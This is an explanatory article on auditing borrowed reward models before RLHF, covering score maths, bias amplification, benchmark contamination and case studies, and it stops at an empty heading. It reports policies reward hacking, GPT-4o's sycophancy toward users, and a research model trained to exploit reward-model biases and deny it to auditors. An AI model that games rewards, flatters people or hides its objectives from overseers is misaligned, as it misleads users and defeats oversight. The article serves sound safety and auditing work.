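# Auditing third-party reward models before reusing them for training

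## What a reward model does and why small biases grow in training

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should predict how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human judgement shapes the reward model beforehand, and the scores stand in for that judgement while the policy is trained.

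Many teams do not train their own reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step of RLHF as either training a reward model or choosing a public one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 166 reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the first benchmark for such models, and most of them had open weights that anyone could download. A third-party reward model carries whatever its makers taught it, including what they taught it by accident. Some of this is bias, meaning a consistent preference for an attribute that people do not want rewarded, such as length for its own sake. An audit tries to find these biases before they pass into a new policy.

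### How preference pairs become a score

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater or a strong language model marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen response is only the better of the two and may still be wrong, as Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some projects let raters say how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually uses only which response they preferred.

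To turn verdicts into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden strength and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a score $r$, then for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

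Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The model that produces the scores is normally a language model with a small linear layer on top, which maps its final internal state to a single number. In training it scores both responses of a pair, the chosen $y_c$ and the rejected $y_r$, and the algorithm minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

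The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect on the reward model's updates.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, so an auditor can't interpret a score of 3.2 by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, along with the policy that ideal training would produce. Score comparisons are therefore meaningful only between responses to the same prompt.

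The loss also doesn't account for why a response won. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The model then fits the data best by adding about 0.4 to the longer answer's score, because $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Even an attribute that wins only 52.5% of otherwise even comparisons adds about 0.1 to a response's score.

### Kinds of reward model in public repositories

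The design just described is a scalar reward model, which much of the literature calls discriminative. It outputs a number without an explanation. All eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are scalar reward models, and Liu and colleagues trained them with the plain Bradley–Terry objective.

A generative reward model writes its judgement in words (*RRC*, 2026), and the training code then extracts a verdict or a grade from the text. Often the model is an ordinary language model with a prompt that explains how to judge. One widely copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, includes an instruction to ignore the length and order of the answers, but whether the judge does so has to be tested. Some generative models grade one response at a time, while others only compare two and so give an auditor no separate scores to subtract.

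Implicit reward models are by-products of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The finished policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it started from together define a score,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is high for responses that DPO made more probable. The constant $\beta$ is a setting of the training run. To compute the score a borrower needs both models, as *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences, points out. On that benchmark the implicit scores of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4, against 68.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of the same size. The two differ in training data as well as in kind, so the comparison alone proves little, but *Why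 is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also starts from the observation that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models into the same kinds. The distinctions matter to an audit mainly for practical reasons. Scalar models are the easiest to test, because one pass per response gives a number, and most published tests concern them.

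### What developers do with the scores

RLHF is the highest-stakes use of a reward model because it changes the policy's weights. The usual algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its relatives, repeatedly sample answers from the policy, score them, and shift probability towards the answers that scored well.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way with N = 16. The number of samples limits how much a bias can grow. If a habit occurs in 10% of answers, a reward model that selected only for that habit would raise it to about 81% at N = 16, because in the other 19% of cases no sample would have it.

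Reward models also filter data. A developer samples many answers, keeps the high-scoring ones and trains a model on them. Malik and colleagues cite the Llama 2 and Llama 3 projects as examples. Liu and colleagues used an interim reward model to help choose the public preference pairs that would train their final reward models. A bias introduced by this filtering becomes part of the dataset and can remain there after the reward model is no longer used.

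### How a bias of 0.1 becomes a habit

An extra 0.1 looks negligible next to the gaps of 1 or 3 above. In RLHF it need not be, and the reason lies in the objective. Training does not maximise the score alone. It also charges a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and so maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

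where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the answer probabilities of two models, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which earlier work had already derived:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The ideal policy is the starting policy with every answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": for each prompt, one common factor rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential comes from a trade-off. Making an answer $k$ times more probable costs $\beta \log k$ in penalty, and it pays to continue until the cost has used up that answer's advantage in score. An advantage of $s$ therefore buys a factor of $e^{s/\beta}$. (Solving the same equation for $r$ gives the implicit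 reward of DPO, up to a constant for each prompt.)

If a reward model scores answers with some attribute 0.1 higher than otherwise equal answers, it favours them by a margin of 52.5 to 47.5. With $\beta$ set to 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the odds of the attribute rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the attribute appeared in 10% of the starting policy's answers, its odds were 1 to 9, or 0.11. They rise to 0.82, which is a frequency of about 45%.

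The result is sensitive to both numbers. Malik and colleagues repeated some runs with $\beta$ at 0.0325, a value included in the table. Every entry assumes a habit that starts at 10%.

| Extra score for the attribute | Predicted preference in an even pair | Ideal frequency, β = 0.1 | Ideal frequency, β = 0.05 | Ideal frequency, β = 0.0325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 15% | 23% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 23% | 45% | 71% |
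| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 86% | 98% |

The second column shows why such biases survive ordinary evaluation. Benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, and a bonus of 0.1 can reverse only pairs whose scores are within 0.1 of each other. The bonus therefore hardly changes the accuracy figure, but it does change the policy trained on those scores.

These frequencies depend on the scale of the scores, which varies between reward models. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Developers therefore commonly normalise scores before training, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and a team divides by it, the example's 0.1 becomes 0.025 and the habit rises to 15% instead of 45%. Interpreting a raw score difference thus requires knowing the spread of the scores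 and the $\beta$ of the planned run. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the same formula with $\beta$ multiplying the score, so a large value there means a weak penalty.

Real training also stops short of the ideal because it runs for a limited number of steps on sampled answers. Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, training progresses very slowly, however accurately the model ranks those answers. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model may change one policy quickly and another hardly at all. The formula is best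 read as a description of where training leads if it continues, rather than a forecast for a particular run.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns higher scores through flaws in the reward model without its answers improving. The habit at 45% is a mild example. In worse cases, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers plot as overoptimisation curves. The KL penalty offers some protection because it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. But it acts on every score difference in the same way, so a team that raises $\beta$ to hold back a bias also holds back the improvements it wanted. If the team does not know which attributes earn a bonus, it has no basis for choosing this tradeoff. Removing the bias from the score does not hold back those improvements.

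### What the borrower does not receive

A team that trains its own reward model knows a good deal about where the model's biases might lie, because it wrote the raters' instructions, has the data and watched the runs that went wrong. A team that reuses someone else's model usually gets the weights, a short description and some benchmark scores.

The instructions and tools that annotators receive noticeably affect the reward model trained on their labels. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators work under three set-ups, on subsets of data checked for comparable quality, and trained a reward model on each result. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average benchmark score rose 0.4 points over a baseline of 71.0. When they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, it rose 1.1 points. Under the full protocol, which added tools such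 as search engines, it rose 3.2 points. These scores measure overall quality, but a protocol that changes the average this much presumably changes particular preferences too. Liu and colleagues concede that their protocol, which tells annotators what to look for, may miss minority preferences. Lambert describes commercial instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

The data is seldom complete either. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that many new teams use off-the-shelf reward models because this data is expensive and difficult to collect. The makers of the InternLM2-Reward series trained it on 2.4 million pairs that they have not released. Liu and colleagues documented their project well, but gaps remain. They gathered 40 million pairs and kept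 26 million, using language models and earlier reward models for most of the sorting. They acknowledge that this filter is not fully interpretable, that it must contain biases of its own, and that not every discarded pair was wrong. They leave the question of why particular pairs were discarded to future work.

Discarded training runs are the hardest thing to recover. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different base models, data mixtures and settings, and reported the best for each combination of base model and data, which is unusually open. Someone who downloads a single checkpoint normally sees only the selected run, although the discarded ones would show which choice of data or base model produced which quirk. Malik and colleagues advise teams planning PPO to rebuild a top-scoring reward model from its recipe in their own set-up rather than use the checkpoint itself.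 A borrower cannot follow that advice if the model's data and instructions are private, and has to learn about the model by testing its scores.

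## Recorded cases in which a reward model misled training

The clearest evidence that a third-party reward model can harm a policy comes from controlled experiments. OpenAI, however, linked the best-documented failures in released products to its own reward signals. Policies have also exploited reward models that researchers trained themselves, and in one project researchers deliberately taught a policy to exploit reward model biases.

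### Two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models that other teams had released. RRM-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model built to judge answers. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose language model that they prompted to act as a judge. The two models picked the right answer almost equally often on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
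|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge then supervised the PPO training of a Qwen3-8B policy. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer that another model had written in advance. The policy earned +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost. It also earned −1 if its answer exceeded the reference's length by more than a set limit, which fell from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones.

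The reward rose steadily under both judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also improved, from an average of 53.9 to 59.1 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The average of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, though Lai and colleagues plot the curve without reporting a final score. They noticed the collapse because they tested both policies at intervals during training. The length limit makes it unlikely that runaway length alone explains the collapse.

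The paper's own explanation is in the last two columns of the table, which give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge's reason missed the decisive difference between the answers. In one illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation and wants comfort. The judge correctly prefers the kinder answer but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A benchmark counts this verdict as accurate because the kinder answer happens to have the bullets, but in training the policy can produce bulleted answers that aren't kind. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the right verdict for an acceptable reason in only 31% of cases, compared with 44% for Qwen3-14B.

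This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A judge's written reason may not be what produced its verdict. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges against them, although its grades agreed well with human ones in a check of 53 cases. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, and sharing a lineage affected the results of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs for RewardBench 2. Across a small set of judges, Lai and colleagues found that being right for an acceptable reason correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 or more, and plain accuracy at 0.38 or less. But they had trained several of those judges to give better reasons, and with so few points one collapsed run can strongly affect a correlation. The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that two judges within a point of each other on three benchmarks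 led the same policy in opposite directions.

Even with the better judge, the policy got worse at mathematics and instruction following, which a team that tested only conversation would have missed. The policy's score on Arena-Hard-v2, a test of open-ended conversation, nearly doubled from 26.5 to 51.0, but its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 64.1, and its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell from 32.0 to 29.6.

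*Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents the full training of a released language model, reports a similar trade-off. The last stage used the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The team chose a public reward model to keep the recipe reproducible, and put this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while science reasoning and instruction following, both of which the team cared about, got worse. This doesn't establish that the reward model was biased, because training on conversational prompts can erode other skills with any reward model.

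When a team reuses a generative reward model, some of the bias can come from the team's own instructions. In an earlier stage of *Rufus-Air*, a language model graded answers against a checklist. When the checklists included desirable but optional items, about ten per prompt, the policy learned to write long, redundant answers that covered as many items as possible. With checklists limited to required content, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training.

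### Image generators and borrowed scorers

Reward models have also misled the training of image generators, where the damage is easier to see because it is visible in the pictures. These reward models score a picture for how much people would like it. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open image generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2, a public scorer. The score kept rising while the colours became oversaturated, and the images collapsed at around step 160. With another scorer, UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The UnifiedReward case is less direct evidence about reusing third-party reward models, because the group that built UnifiedReward overlaps with the group that wrote the paper.

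Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on a step in the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO, generates several outputs for one prompt and compares their scores. It converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

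If four pictures score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation hides the fact that the pictures in the second set are practically equal. A tiny preference for saturated colour can therefore affect the generator's training as much as a large difference in quality. Razin and colleagues found that training slows down when scores are nearly equal, but this offers little protection here because the division restores the missing spread.

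This account supports the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, which replaces scores with the share of pairwise comparisons that each picture wins, but results from a text model independently support the account. In the web-search stage of *Rufus-Air*, a language model graded answers with partial credit and did not always give the same answer the same grade. If one of 16 attempts scored higher than the rest and the others tied, it received an advantage of 3.75 whether it led by a full point or by a tenth, because the advantage was divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The team ran the training with and without this division and changed nothing else. The run without it did better at every matched evaluation, with held-out scores of 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

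The problem extends beyond one generator. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes oversaturated colours, visible artefacts and monotonous style as typical of late training. It also describes a loss of variety. Scorers tend to rate certain styles, compositions and colour schemes higher, and a generator trained against them for long enough produces little else. A judge who looks at one picture at a time may not notice this.

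Third-party reward models can still be useful. *HPSv3* (2025) reports the same training with four reward models, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and all four improved the quality and appeal of the images. HPSv3 led to noticeably less reward hacking than the others, but its developers made that comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The results still fit the pattern in the other cases, in which a reward model can improve a model early in training and damage it later.

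### Plain PPO against a reward model trained for the purpose

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the fullest description of what a language model writes once it has learned to exploit its reward model, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained the reward model themselves from Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on a public set of preference pairs, and it ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. The policy was also derived from Gemma2-2B. The case therefore applies to third-party reward models only by analogy, although many public reward models are trained in much the same way.

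In plain PPO, the reward rose while the policy lost more and more comparisons with the model it had started from. After one pass through the data, the policy won 0.37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where 50% is an even match. Its average answer length, as measured by the benchmark, had grown from 899 to 2,008, and its score on the conversation test MT-Bench had dropped from 4.56 to 1.93 out of 10. The LLM DeepSeek-V3 judged these comparisons, but a result this lopsided hardly depends on the judge's quirks.

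Fu and colleagues read the answers and identified three recurring patterns:

- The policy inserted impressive words into text that made no sense. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, it wrote of "silicon's sacred architectural realm" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".
- It wrote far too much.
- It stayed on the topic without doing what the user had asked. Asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it described beaches, snorkelling and spas at length and gave no comparison.

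The third pattern is the hardest to catch by skimming, because the text is fluent and relevant. A keyword check would pass it too.

A weak KL penalty contributed to the failure. The standard penalty coefficient in these runs was 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used. By the formula for the ideal policy, at 0.005 an unearned reward bonus of 0.1 for a habit would multiply the odds of that habit by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, so the penalty would do almost nothing to limit the habit. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward fell and the win rate improved.

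Plain PPO runs on a second dataset used four base models, each with a newly trained reward model. Gemma2-2B declined gradually after about 10,000 steps. Gemma2-9B's reward rose without real improvement from about step 1,500, then collapsed after step 2,600, and its win rate fell to zero. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed, but Qwen3-4B-Base did not. With GRPO instead of PPO, Llama-3.1-8B avoided a sudden collapse, but its win rate slid from about 68% to 52% as the reward continued to rise. A reward model that worked well for one team may therefore fail for another that uses a different policy or algorithm.

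### OpenAI's in-house reward signals

Two ChatGPT failures have unusually detailed public explanations. Neither involved a third-party reward model, but both show how a well-equipped developer can miss a flawed reward.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check,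 and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This early assessment covers the combined changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Standard evaluations before release found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to correct the error because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After monitoring early use for two days, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

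The second failure took months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblin references asked for both words to be included in the investigation. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

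Goblin mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as common per answer as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Anyone reusing a third-party reward model can run much the same comparison, because it requires only responses and scores.

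OpenAI had applied this reward only to conversations with the Nerdy personality, yet the habit of mentioning creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in other conversations. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to reuse of the model's own outputs. Outputs that mentioned creatures earned high scores, some became training examples for later models, and those models mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training on examples that contained many mentions of goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage them.

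### A model trained to exploit reward model biases

A policy might learn to do whatever reward models like, rather than just a single habit such as the goblins. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a model with that objective and trained it to conceal the fact. Four teams then investigated it in what the company called an auditing game. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a version of the model based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

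Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films, urge people to vote, add populations in brackets after the names of countries or write numbers with needless decimals. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them by how many of the applicable biases each one exploited. They used DPO to train the model towards the two highest-scoring answers and away from the two lowest. Finally, they trained it to deny that it was exploiting the biases.

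Sheshadri and colleagues left five reward-model biases out of the DPO training. The model had learned about these five from text but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. DPO on the other biases made it exploit these too. This training had apparently strengthened a general tendency to exploit whatever the model had learned about reward models.

An automated interrogator had often obtained confessions from the model before the final round, but afterward its success rate dropped to almost zero, even when it was told which biases to ask about. Two indirect methods had worked at least occasionally on Anthropic's original model. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples. The other has the model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, and did so in 11.4%. Both methods essentially failed on the replication.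 The researchers did find an internal feature that became active where the model exploited a bias, but they did not test whether this would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

The replication's training used a classifier to count the biases rather than an actual reward model, and the model had learned from documents which responses reward models supposedly score highly. The experiment shows that a policy can pursue reward model biases in general and hide that it is doing so, but not how often ordinary training with a borrowed reward model leads to this behavior. This gives auditors a reason to examine the reward model before training, when there is no policy yet that could conceal anything.

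### Why failures in products may go unreported

None of these cases shows a borrowed reward model harming a released product. Rufus-Air comes closest, but its documented loss occurred in a training experiment. Public cases of such harm seem to be rare, but that is weak evidence that the harm is rare, because several things would keep it from becoming public.

Only a separate measure of quality reveals the damage, because the usual training plots show just the reward and the distance from the starting policy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that many production teams omit that measurement or make it only at the end. Researchers saw the damage in the experiments with RRM-32B and Gemma2-2B because they had set up such a measurement in advance.

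A team that notices a bad habit in its model still has to find the source. OpenAI had its training outputs, the scores from each reward signal and the people who had designed those signals, yet it took several months to trace the goblin mentions. For GPT-4o, it could identify only a combination of likely causes. A team that combines a downloaded reward model with other rewards and purchased data would find it harder to single out one component, particularly if the habit were as innocuous as occasionally mentioning goblins.

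Companies also have little to gain from announcing that a free reward model they downloaded spoiled a training run, and if they catch the problem before release, they can discard the run without reporting it. Users can't make up for the missing reports, because they see only the finished product and seldom know which reward model helped train it.

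## Checking where the model comes from and what its benchmark scores mean

An audit can begin with the reward model's model card, technical report and repository, before anyone runs the model. These usually list which model it was fine-tuned from, whose preferences it was trained on and how to format its input. They also include benchmark scores, which are harder to interpret. A model may score well partly because its developers trained it on the benchmark's prompts. Even without this contamination, a high score is weaker evidence that the model will work well in RLHF than its leaderboard rank suggests.

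### The desk check

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model from 2024, is a good example because it is more fully documented than most. Its developer, Skywork, lists the base model on the model card as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model of that size. The exact version of the base model can affect benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues turned several relatives of Llama 3.1 8B into reward models, using the same mixture of preference data for each, and tested them on RewardBench 2. The reward model built on the raw base model averaged 64.9. Those built on three successive stages of Tulu 3, an open chat model with the same base, averaged 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7, and the one built on Meta's Instruct version averaged 72.8. Reward models also rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, and Christian and colleagues found that they inherit some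 of the base model's values.

The audit should next establish who or what chose the better response in each preference pair. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of this model's training data. In the first version, which had 81,973 pairs, 17% of the labels came from people, 10% from GPT-4, and 73% from another reward model, ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8B Llama model above answers from 70B ones, so they subtracted up to 0.1 from some scores when selecting pairs. This changed which pairs they kept, but the response that ArmoRM had scored higher in each pair still counted as the better one, so ArmoRM's other preferences passed into the labels.

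A reward model also needs its input in a fixed layout, called the chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the answer. Formatting mistakes are easy to miss because the model returns a number for any text. Skywork warns that one common way of preparing the text inserts the start-of-sequence marker twice. For the related 27-billion-parameter model, a default setting in the software that runs it can significantly degrade performance.

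The card also includes a test of the set-up, which lists the scores that a right and a wrong answer to a sum about sharing apples should receive. The 8B model scores them 13.69 and −9.19, and the 27B model 0.56 and −8.5. An auditor who can't come close to these numbers has probably made a mistake in the template or the settings. The score ranges also differ between the two models, even though they were trained on the same data. The gap between the answers is 22.9 for the 8B model and 9.1 for the 27B model. A data filter that kept every answer scoring above 5 would keep the right answer with the 8B model and discard it with the 27B model. The auditor should therefore record the mean and spread of the scores on answers from the policy the team plans to train.

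The tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model reads, matters mainly for PPO. If the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, the training code has to convert each answer back into text and tokenize it again for the reward model. Malik and colleagues considered this complicated enough to use only reward models with the policy's own tokenizer. Best-of-N sampling and data filtering work on finished text, so a mismatch matters much less for them.

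The weights, the base model and the training data can each have their own licence. Skywork's licence permits commercial use under conditions, and Skywork asks users in the model card not to deploy the model in internet services without a security review. Meta licenses the base model separately. Some of the preference data contains answers and verdicts from commercial models, whose providers set terms for using the outputs.

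### Candidates that share data

Auditing several reward models, or averaging their scores, lets one correct another's mistakes only if their mistakes differ. ArmoRM supplied most of Skywork-Reward's labels, although the two look independent on a leaderboard. The Skywork data also includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a data set whose makers released their own reward model. Liu and colleagues report that other teams widely adopted the Skywork data. Of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2, seven come from Skywork and two are their own, trained partly on Skywork's 2024 data.

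If the documents don't show whether two reward models share an origin, comparing their errors can help. Suppose each model misjudges 15% of a set of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of the pairs. If both are wrong on 8%, they may share a fault, although hard or mislabelled pairs would also raise the figure. Comparing each model with one of unrelated origin helps to distinguish the two explanations.

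### How benchmark prompts entered Skywork's data

Skywork released the first version of its preference data in September 2024, and by October a reward model trained on it topped the RewardBench leaderboard. While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, published the evidence in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

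The overlap came from a part of the data called Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had written using the Magpie method. This method gives a chat model only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model continues the text with a plausible user request. Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts, so that it reproduced them from memory. Liu and colleagues report this suspicion but call the root cause unclear. The prompts needn't have come from RewardBench itself, because one of the benchmark's sources had taken some of its prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set.

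Lambert's script looked for runs of seven to 13 words that appeared in both RewardBench and Skywork's training data. It matched 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, or 23%, and flagged 5,402 training prompts. Of the 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 were mathematics or coding problems. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, reissued the data as version 0.2 and retrained both reward models. Lambert published the overlapping prompts and added a warning flag to the leaderboard for models known to have used the first version.

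Version 0.2 still contains 445 prompts that match 460 benchmark prompts. Liu and colleagues describe the remaining overlap as minor and probably benign. They also ran the script on two other popular data sets. Preference 700K matched 800 benchmark prompts, more than Skywork's first version did, and Nectar matched 381. The absence of a warning flag is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

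It is less clear whether the overlap had inflated any scores. The shared text was in the prompts, while the responses and verdicts in Skywork's data came from elsewhere. After retraining without the overlapping pairs, the 8B model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs taught preferences at odds with RewardBench's. However, they also used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the pairs.

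Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its prompts, by choosing training data according to the resulting benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues refined their data further and reached 95.5 and 96.8 on RewardBench with the two models. They didn't release these versions, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains came from better reward signals or from overfitting to the benchmark.

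*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) tests the same suspicion on Skywork's next generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, which had gained on every benchmark at once and whose training data Skywork had not released. Wang used JudgeBench, another test of judges, whose 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, leaving the questions and answers otherwise intact. Four Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, a version trained on 14 million more pairs, lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, below the version trained without those pairs.

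The 13.6-point drop looks like a sign of familiarity with the benchmark's format. Wang calls it possible rather than definite contamination, and on 154 questions it amounts to 21 answers. Wang also suspected the base model, because Llama-based versions beat Qwen-based ones by an average of 6.4 points after training on identical data. That gap can be explained without contamination. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap of about 6 points on RewardBench 2 when they trained on either of two data sets alone, but it vanished when they combined the two.

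If the training data is public, an auditor can run Lambert's public script, though it will miss paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. An auditor without access to the data can still use Wang's approach, which is to change something in the benchmark that shouldn't matter and compare the drop in score with the drops of similar models.

### What the main benchmarks measure

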